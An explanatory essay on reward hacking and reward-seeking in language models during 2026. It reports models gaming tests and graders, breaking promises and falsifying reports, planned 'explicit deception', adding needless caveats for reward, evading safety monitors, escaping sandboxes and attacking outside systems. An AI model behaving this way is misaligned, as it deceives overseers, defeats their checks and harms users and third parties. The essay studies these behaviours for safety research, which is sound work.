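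This training worked, at least on easy measures. The constitutions also included an arbitrary preference for certain cheeses, and the trained models chose those cheeses almost every time. But the two versions without an underlying value made models somewhat more likely than the original to take harmful actions in agentic scenarios, so success with the judge did not extend to everything the rules covered.

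The team then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, it rewarded them for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, compared with 60% for the models with constitutions. After 120 steps, the rates were almost the same. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change, but the rate was still 65%.

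In 92% of the harmful answers from models with constitutions, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't cover the request, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The same kind of argument appeared in 34% of the original model's harmful answers. The trained models still referred to their rules, but the reward had taught them to read the rules narrowly. In a second experiment, with exploitable coding tasks, models with constitutions also learned to cheat. Adding conversational questions about the constitution, rewarded by the judge, did not reduce the cheating.

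The three constitutions held up about equally badly. Khursheed and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Li and colleagues (2026), who found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse. Li and colleagues did not then reward rule-breaking, so both results could be right. Explanations may guide a model's behavior when the reward is neutral or favors the same behavior, but be overridden when training keeps rewarding the opposite.

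The reasons in the comparison were also weak. One constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which explains much less than a long account of why harm matters. The study used one fairly small model, trained once on each constitution, and deliberately rewarded rule-breaking in a large share of the training. It doesn't show whether fuller reasons would hold up when only an occasional task rewards a loophole, which is closer to what a commercial developer would face.

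## July and August 2026: models that act on what they think the grader rewards

A model that exploits its tests may be repeating, out of habit, a trick that training reinforced, or it may be working out what its grader probably rewards and acting on that. Researchers call the second behavior reward-seeking. It matters for written principles because a reward-seeking assistant could understand a constitution well and still treat it only as a clue to what the judge will reward.

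A model acting from habit and a reward-seeker would respond differently to news about the grader. For example, an assistant might deny having a system prompt because its judges used to prefer the denial. If the denial is a habit, it will probably continue until further training reinforces some other reply. If the assistant is a reward-seeker, it could stop as soon as it learns that the judges have begun to penalize the lie, and start again if it learns that they have gone back to preferring it.

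Ordinary testing can't tell a reward-seeker from a model whose goals match its developers', because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured how much the models' behaviour shifted to match. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

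### Implanting a belief

The simplest approach would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and this sometimes works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

But capable models often recognize such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did so when the prompt described a grader whose taste conflicted with the users', and it wrote code in the users' style. Another model chose the users explicitly because it expected graders to reward that choice, so the test would have misclassified a reward-seeker as a loyal assistant.

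The team instead used synthetic document fine-tuning. An AI model writes thousands of documents, such as textbooks, memos and news articles, as if some invented fact were true, and the model under study learns to predict their text. In one invented screencast script, OpenAI's graders regard list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, as a strong sign of expertise. The documents describe only what somebody rewards or prefers, because if they also described AI models changing their code in response, the model under study could simply imitate them.

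Most of the experiments used three choices of coding style with no right answer. A program can build a list with a comprehension or a loop, put text in single or double quotation marks, and either catch errors or stop when they occur. The experiments set the grader against the users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law on code clarity. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it.

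### Why the grader needs an opponent

A model that reads only that the grader likes comprehensions, and then writes more of them, may be seeking reward, but it may also have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer, and it confounded their first experiments. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began to use them. The shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described, so the experiments could not show whom the model was trying to please.

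Their solution was to fine-tune two copies of each model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature f and another party prefers its opposite. In the second copy's documents, the two preferences are swapped. With R for the share of answers that contain f,

gap = R(grader prefers f, other party opposes it) − R(grader opposes f, other party prefers it)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

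A simple model of the choice explains what the swap achieves. Let b be a copy's ordinary log-odds of using f, let g be the pull of the grader's preference in either direction, and let d be the pull of the other party's. The first copy's log-odds are b + g − d and the second's are b − g + d, so

gap in log-odds = 2 × (g − d)

The model's ordinary taste, b, cancels out. If the documents had described only the grader, a model that cared only about users but guessed that they agreed with the grader would also have shown a positive gap. Here the documents state that users disagree with the grader, so that model's gap is negative. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because the model could be ignoring both parties or following both equally.

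Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a percentage can't change much when a feature is already very rare or very common. To avoid infinite values, they add two imaginary answers to the real ones, one with the feature and one without it.

### Models with known aims

To check the method, the team trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For example, when the grader-pleasing version had to choose between comprehensions and loops, the gap between the grader and the users was 81 percentage points.

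The results for the user-pleasing version were less clear, because it leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The team attributes this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader. Training had still moved the version towards the users. These explanations are plausible, but they also mean that the direction of a small gap doesn't reliably show whom a model is trying to please.

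A harder test used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Redwood had trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files containing their tests. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for comprehensions on the short Python problems.

| Model | Opponent of the grader | Before hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
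| GPT-OSS 120B | Average of all three | 33 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Users | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of all three | 2 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 | 7 |

The gap grew for all three style features, even though the documents did not mention the exploits that these models had learned and quotation marks have nothing to do with editing a test file. So the training had taught GPT-OSS something more general than a set of exploits. The measurement agrees with Redwood's independent impression that GPT-OSS absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi did. Kimi's smaller gap is harder to interpret because the documents were all about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have no particular influence on a model from another company.

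Yudelson and Ivanov had also trained these two base models to hack, and found almost none of the broader misbehaviour that Anthropic reported in November 2025. If the two pairs of hacking models are similar, a model can become much more attentive to its grader without developing a bad character, and tests designed to catch bad character could miss the change.

### The trend across an o3 run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that trained o3 for capability, with no safety training. For each checkpoint, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies, one for each combination of three style features, six pairings of the four parties and two directions of preference. They then measured the copies' coding style on 14 sets of tasks. Ten of these sets presented a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only the style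 of the code.

Averaged over all 14, the grader's advantage over each of the other parties grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The estimated probability that it grew rounds to 1.000 in all three cases. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

The results varied by task. On the short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, the probability that the gap grew was at least 0.99 against every opponent. But on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, it was only 0.17 for the grader against users, so that gap probably shrank. On ordinary agentic programming exercises, the evidence for growth was weak against all three opponents. The team does not know why, but suggests that these tasks may prompt less thought about grading or less recall of the documents.

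Recall is also the most serious rival explanation for the whole trend. If a copy recalls the documents in only some attempts and behaves normally in the rest, the raw gap shrinks in proportion. A model that recalled them in 60% of attempts instead of 20% would show three times the gap, even if its behavior when it recalled them stayed the same. The late checkpoint did mention the invented preferences more often, with the share rising from about 1% to 11% in the longest reasoning on the ten moral-conflict tasks.

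When the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the probability of growth stayed at 0.997 or higher. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten tasks, and none on several. Other checks showed the same trend, including one that compared answers of similar length and one that used raw percentages. I think the increase is most likely real, though better recall probably explains part of its size.

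This comes closest so far to directly linking the amount of reinforcement learning to reward-seeking. However, it comes from a single run, and the checkpoints are labeled from early to late rather than by distance in nats. Nobody outside OpenAI can use it to estimate how much training another developer could run before the same tendency appeared.

### Promises and falsified reports

The team also tested a choice with more serious consequences than the use of quotation marks. In one scenario, a model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use the tool. The model can keep the promise and admit that it can't finish the task, or break the promise and use the tool.

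One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these positions. The table gives the rate of broken promises in about 300 attempts per condition, and the gaps calculated from those rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
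|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

A log-odds gap of 4.2 multiplies the odds of a broken promise by 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint. In the tilt formula, a converged training run would need a tilt strength of 4.2 to produce the same shift for a reply scoring one point higher. The two copies here differed only in what they had read about the grader and the leadership.

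The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did make it break fewer promises. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, and the researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest in general. By the late checkpoint, the documents had this effect only when they said it was the grader who wanted honesty.

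In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that a grader would run unit tests and fail an unfinished task, described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. This is hard to describe as a misunderstanding of what the leadership wanted. However, the team picked this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this openly.

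In a second scenario, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader again made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one. Both scenarios resemble the invented documents fairly closely, which probably made the beliefs easier to recall than they would be in ordinary work.

### Awareness of a grader

Claude models also reason about grading during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says the model tends to reason about how a grader will judge its output, which seemed to have "only modest behavioral effects". Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement-learning episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

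Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The classifiers could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and the distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

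A model can think about its grader without seeking reward. It may ignore the grader or even act against it, just as a student may know exactly how an examiner marks essays and still write what she believes. The 5% figure measures how often thoughts about the grader occurred, but not whether a different thought would have produced a different answer.

The Fable 5 result goes further because intervening on the representation changed what the model did. But in most training tasks the grader and the user want the same thing, so a model that thinks about the tests to understand the task would also do worse without that thought. Researchers can tell which of the two the model follows only when they conflict. The OpenAI and Apollo researchers describe the Anthropic figures as grader-awareness results consistent with their trend, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

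The opposite error is also possible, because a model may act on its grader's preferences without mentioning the grader in its reasoning. When prompts revealed those preferences, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. A developer who relied on written reasoning would have missed some of these cases.

An earlier incident shows how awareness can affect ordinary work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed Claude Mythos Preview had begun to leave notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model was also writing the notes on tasks that had none. It had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. A caveat can improve a single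 reply, as the stock reassurance could in the early constitutional AI experiments, but when a model adds caveats indiscriminately, readers can no longer tell which doubts are real. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

### A reward-seeker trained on purpose

Anthropic later tested what such training could do without its usual precautions, and published the results on 31 August 2026 as *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, alongside the account of its security changes. It trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real reinforcement-learning environments. For each environment, either a model had exploited it in an actual training run or reviewers had found that a model could.

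The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm for the sake of a task. It tampered with its own reward function, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building biological weapons, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. In scenarios based partly on real incidents from that summer, it broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and attacked other systems. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so no real system was at risk.

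Before this training, the same model did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The first comparison shows that not every Opus-class model would act this way in such simulations. It doesn't show whether the cause was the exploitable tasks or additional reinforcement learning in general. The comparison with the public models helps distinguish the two, because those models also went through a great deal of reinforcement learning, but on environments that Anthropic had tried to filter.

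These environments came from Anthropic's real training, which makes the experiment more realistic than one with invented tasks. But it used only faulty ones, a far higher concentration than any developer would knowingly allow. Still, during a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The company also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

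The quality of the environments may therefore matter more than the amount of training. The company says faulty environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. It also suspects its spring clean-up prevented worse incidents, though it has no production model trained without the clean-up for comparison.

The o3 result suggests that filtering may not be enough. Højmark and colleagues hypothesize that predicting what a grader will reward is useful in almost every environment, so extended training could reinforce the strategy even where there is nothing to exploit. They did not measure how many of o3's training tasks were exploitable, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from faulty tasks.

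### What later preference training might do

An assistant goes through further training before it is finished, including training on judgements of its honesty and harmlessness. Whether this removes reward-seeking is the most important open question about these results. Suppose the grader rewards honesty on some set of prompts, so that a reward-seeking assistant answers them as honestly as a sincere one. Their answers earn equal rewards, so training doesn't favour either disposition. If the grader makes mistakes that a model can predict, the reward-seeker scores slightly higher.

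In the broken-promise experiment, the late checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of attempts once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only the copy with that belief might have concluded that it was trustworthy. Preference training that rewards honesty could similarly teach the model what the judge rewards, while leaving it just as ready to lie for a judge with different preferences.

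There is some early evidence for this worry. Højmark and colleagues cite work by several of them which found that training models not to scheme generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They call this support preliminary. Another hint is that GPT-OSS 120B, a released model, already favoured the grader by 33 points before Redwood trained it to hack. But a gap in a single model is less reliable than a change in the gap, because the documents about graders may have been more believable than those about users or leadership. Kimi K2.5, also a released model, had almost no gap.

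Anthropic reports evidence that adding environments designed for alignment training can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking behaviour. This reduction benefits users whatever its cause. The model may have become less motivated by reward, or it may have learned that graders now penalize such behaviour. These explanations predict different behaviour only when the model believes that nobody is grading it or that the grader wants something else.

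Applying the contrastive method to the same model before and after preference training could separate them. If the gap shrank along with the misbehaviour, the training would have changed what the model responds to. If the misbehaviour disappeared while the gap stayed large, the training would have taught the model only what the new grader rewards. The o3 checkpoints can't settle this because none of them had been through safety training.

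Even that experiment would depend on whether the model really believed the documents. According to Anthropic's summary, its 2025 study *Believe It or Not* found that the technique sometimes, but not always, implants genuine beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe repeatedly before models used the invented facts in their own work, and they warn that a small gap in a new model might mean only that the recipe had failed. A more capable model might also notice that somebody had altered its beliefs and change its behavior in response.

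The method also measures how ready a model is to act on a belief about what a grader wants, not how often it does so in everyday use. It gives the model an unusually definite belief and then observes whether the model acts on it. In everyday use, an assistant may have no such belief, or it may rely on a rough sense of what pleases users in conversation and think about graders only in coding tasks that resemble its training. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A large gap on Python problems is a reason to test how the same model applies a constitution in conversation, but not a substitute for that test.

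We also can't tell from the gap why a model follows its grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might want approval so that developers leave another of its goals unchanged. Its behavior under supervision would be the same in either case, but could differ greatly once it believed that its graders no longer had power over it. In the second case, the model would also have a motive to hide its other goal, however much preference training it received.

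Developers are adding tests that resemble known failures. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic added a misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope, so the only acceptable response is to stop. This would catch a model that persists out of habit, but it is less likely to catch a reward-seeking model that recognizes the exercise, because stopping scores well.

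## July to December 2026: how often released models exploit loopholes

In the second half of 2026, several outside organisations counted how often released models exploit loopholes. The models had completed all of their developers' training, including training on judgements of honesty, so the counts reflect the combined effect of every stage.

### Five models in a cybersecurity test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Each model had to break into a simulated computer system to find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. Hacking was allowed, but only within a set scope. AISI counted an action as cheating if the model used it as a shortcut to the goal and it was out of scope or against the rules. An AI monitor read the models' reasoning and actions and marked attempts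 to cheat.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates that AISI published as a chart. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI treats these as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. With 475 independent runs, the margin of error on 14.1% is about 3 percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, GPT-5.4 probably tries to cheat more often than Mythos Preview, but chance could explain the differences between models with adjacent ranks.

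AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, matter a great deal. Five models from two developers are limited evidence for that conclusion. *CheatBench* compared models released further apart and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, cheated less than later models on the same tasks. The older models came across fewer opportunities to cheat and took fewer of those they found. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, argues that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, which could be true even if the rate of hacking stayed the same.

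In the most striking case from AISI's tests, the institute had accidentally made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

It is harder to tell what these models understood than in the coding experiments, where the reasoning nearly always mentioned the conflict. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, because it controls how much reasoning it writes. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they called their actions wrong less than half the time, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took it.

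### Plain bans and threats

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested how much cheating rates depend on instructions. They gave 22 models web access and 23 hacking challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark. One version of the prompt did not mention cheating. Another told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The harshest version listed the forbidden actions in more detail and warned that the evaluation was monitored and that cheating meant automatic failure.

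On average, models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks with no ban, 18.6% with the plain ban and 8.5% with the threat. Three of the models were also in AISI's study:

| Model | AISI | Cybench, no ban | Cybench, plain ban | Cybench, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

The Cybench figures are rough, since a single task out of 23 is 4.3%. Even so, the two models rank differently across the evaluations. Opus 4.7 cheated less than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests, but twice as often on Cybench when the prompt didn't forbid cheating.

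The 33% figure probably overstates deliberate rule-breaking, because it includes models that looked up a published solution when nobody had told them not to. A user who only wanted the flag might have welcomed this. The same excuse doesn't apply to the 18.6% figure.

Some models cheated on tasks they could have solved honestly. Without a ban, Claude Opus 4.8 captured 19 flags, 11 of them in runs where it cheated. With the plain ban, it captured 20 and cheated for none of them. This is consistent with the formula for pass-or-fail rewards, in which training removes only failures and so leaves in place a shortcut that the model already takes often.

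A model that respects the user's wishes should stop cheating when the prompt simply forbids it, while one that mainly pursues a high score has a reason to stop only if cheating would make it fail the task. Gemini 3 Flash cheated on 70% of tasks under the simple ban, more than with no ban, and on none when threatened with failure. This looks like reward-seeking, but the prompt with the threat also included a fuller explanation of the rules, so part of the change could be due to clarity. An experiment that added the threat without the extra detail would separate the effect of the threat from that of the explanation.

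### When cheating decides the score

Evaluators also have to decide how to interpret a successful cheat when judging a model's ability. In June 2026 METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time.

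METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had from any other public model in the same setup. In one task, for example, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. The estimate of its ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
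| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, and its time horizon is shorter than those tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is much longer. If the cheating runs are discarded, four of the remaining six are successes, or 67%.

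None of these treatments is clearly right. The usual rule penalizes a model for cheating on tasks it could have done honestly, as Opus 4.8 did on Cybench. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with skills it may lack. Discarding those runs would probably also overstate its ability, because a model probably cheats more on tasks that are too hard for it. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thinks the model it tested was not far ahead of its competitors.

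If evaluators count cheating as failure, a model that cheats a lot will look less capable than it is, which could also hide a real link between cheating and capability.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026) investigated and judged that the agents did this mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their task. This resembles the reward-seeking that researchers had measured in o3, but one incident is little evidence of how often released models behave this way.

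### Comparing developers

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in an objective or in the evaluation criteria without completing the intended task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

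The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%. Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The rate for xAI's Grok 4.7 was 50.9%.

The ranking of the top models is uncertain. Gray Swan's interval for Opus 5.5's exploit rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If GPT-6.2 Astra had 125 runs, five for each scenario, then its 0.8% rate comes from a single exploit, and its true rate could be more than 4%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

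Gray Swan's 0.8% and AISI's 7.8% are not directly comparable, so the gap doesn't show that models became ten times more honest in five months. AISI tested older models, and all its tasks were cybersecurity challenges, where it can be hard to tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking. Gray Swan's scenarios include ordinary office and engineering work. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. AISI's definition would cover this only if the deletion was a shortcut and was either out of scope or against the rules. The two organisations also detect cheating in different ways, and AISI's figures are minimums.

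The tracker is easier to compare with *CheatBench*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in September. *CheatBench* has ten categories of tasks, ranging from mathematical research to board games. In most of them, the instructions make clear that the agent should do its own work, and the researchers plant a clue that leads to an answer key or somebody else's solution. For instance, an agent asked to work out where a photograph was taken may notice that a nearby file holds the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing it does not.

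| Model | *CheatBench* | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | between 0.7% and 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Gray Swan's announcement gives only a range for the group of models that includes GPT-6 Astra. The same models rank best and worst across the tests, so the large differences are unlikely to come from the quirks of one benchmark. Astra's results, however, differ sharply between tests.

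### What the spread implies about training

Models from the leading developers exploit loopholes at different rates, so heavy reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a similar tendency to do so, and other training choices must matter a great deal. One objection is that developers don't disclose how much reinforcement learning they use, and the models with low rates may simply have had less of it.

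Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% on Gray Swan's tracker, more than three times the rate of its successor, Opus 5.5. On *CheatBench*, excluding the sycophancy category, the older model cheated 49% of the time and the newer one 11%. Anthropic is unlikely to have trained Opus 5.5 much less than Opus 5. The results don't show what Anthropic changed, though it had said in August that it was removing faulty training environments and adding environments designed for alignment.

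More reinforcement learning can still raise the rate of exploits when other things stay similar. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. R1-Zero exploited the shortcuts substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but had far less reinforcement learning.

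The tilt formula is consistent with both findings. The odds of an exploit at 62.8% are about 209 times the odds at 0.8%. Suppose a developer trained two copies of one model at a tilt strength of 5, with graders that differed only in how they scored the exploit. A difference of just over one point in that score would produce the same ratio of odds. This is only an illustration, because the real models have different base models and histories, but it shows that strong pressure can make exploits either rare or common, depending on what the grader rewards.

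### What a low rate can mean

If a model rarely exploits loopholes in a test, it could have good intentions. It could also have had few opportunities, its developer could have fixed those particular loopholes, or it could have recognized the test and avoided them for that reason.

Opportunity is the easiest of these to check, because

rate of exploitation = chance of finding a loophole × chance of using it once found

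How often a model exploits loopholes depends on how many it finds and how many of those it uses, so two models with the same rate can behave quite differently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separated the two factors in two open models fine-tuned on examples of exploits. When asked to look for loopholes in new kinds of tasks, both models found about 35%. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited loopholes in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. Since the models were about equally able to find loopholes, the difference must lie mainly in how readily they used them.

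The software around a model also affects its opportunities to cheat. *CheatBench* ran six models both in their developers' own agent software and in a general-purpose alternative. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time in Meta's software and 97% of the time in the alternative. The other five models' cheating rates differed by at most 12 percentage points.

If developers fixed particular loopholes, cheating rates would be uneven across tasks, and there is good evidence that they are. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in *CheatBench*'s software-engineering tasks, where it is available in the project's version history, but it cheated at least 82% of the time in seven of the other nine categories. A page from the US standards agency NIST had described agents searching version histories in this way on a popular coding benchmark, so developers had good reason to train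 against that exploit. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the categories, yet it opened a planted archive containing a proof, or tried to, in 62% of the mathematical research tasks, an exception that a person with a settled objection to cheating would probably not make.

It is much harder to establish whether models behave better because they recognize a test. *CheatBench* found that agents cheated no less often in episodes where they said they suspected a test of their honesty. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. The overall finding counts against the idea that models hide their cheating whenever they suspect a test. But finding an obvious planted clue could both make a model suspicious and give it the chance to cheat, which would mask any restraint the suspicion caused. Models may also recognize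 a test without saying so.

A better experiment would change only the model's belief about whether anyone is grading it, and measure whether it exploits loopholes more or less often. The contrastive method that OpenAI and Apollo Research applied to o3 comes close. No such result seems to be public for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the models for which it would be most informative.

Tests that a developer builds after training a model are also useful, because the model can't have learned those specific tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), revised six days after its release, now distinguishes these from its other alignment tests. The revision also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The 47% that *CheatBench* measured later that month supports this caution.

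A low rate is also less reassuring when a model does many tasks. At 0.8% per task, a model has a 55% chance of exploiting at least one loophole in 100 independent tasks. Most real tasks presumably offer fewer loopholes than Gray Swan's scenarios, but companies run agents on far more than 100 tasks.

METR found the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the problem and would probably also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on *CheatBench*, similarly says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that reinforcement learning may inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors. METR says ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out, because doing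 so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
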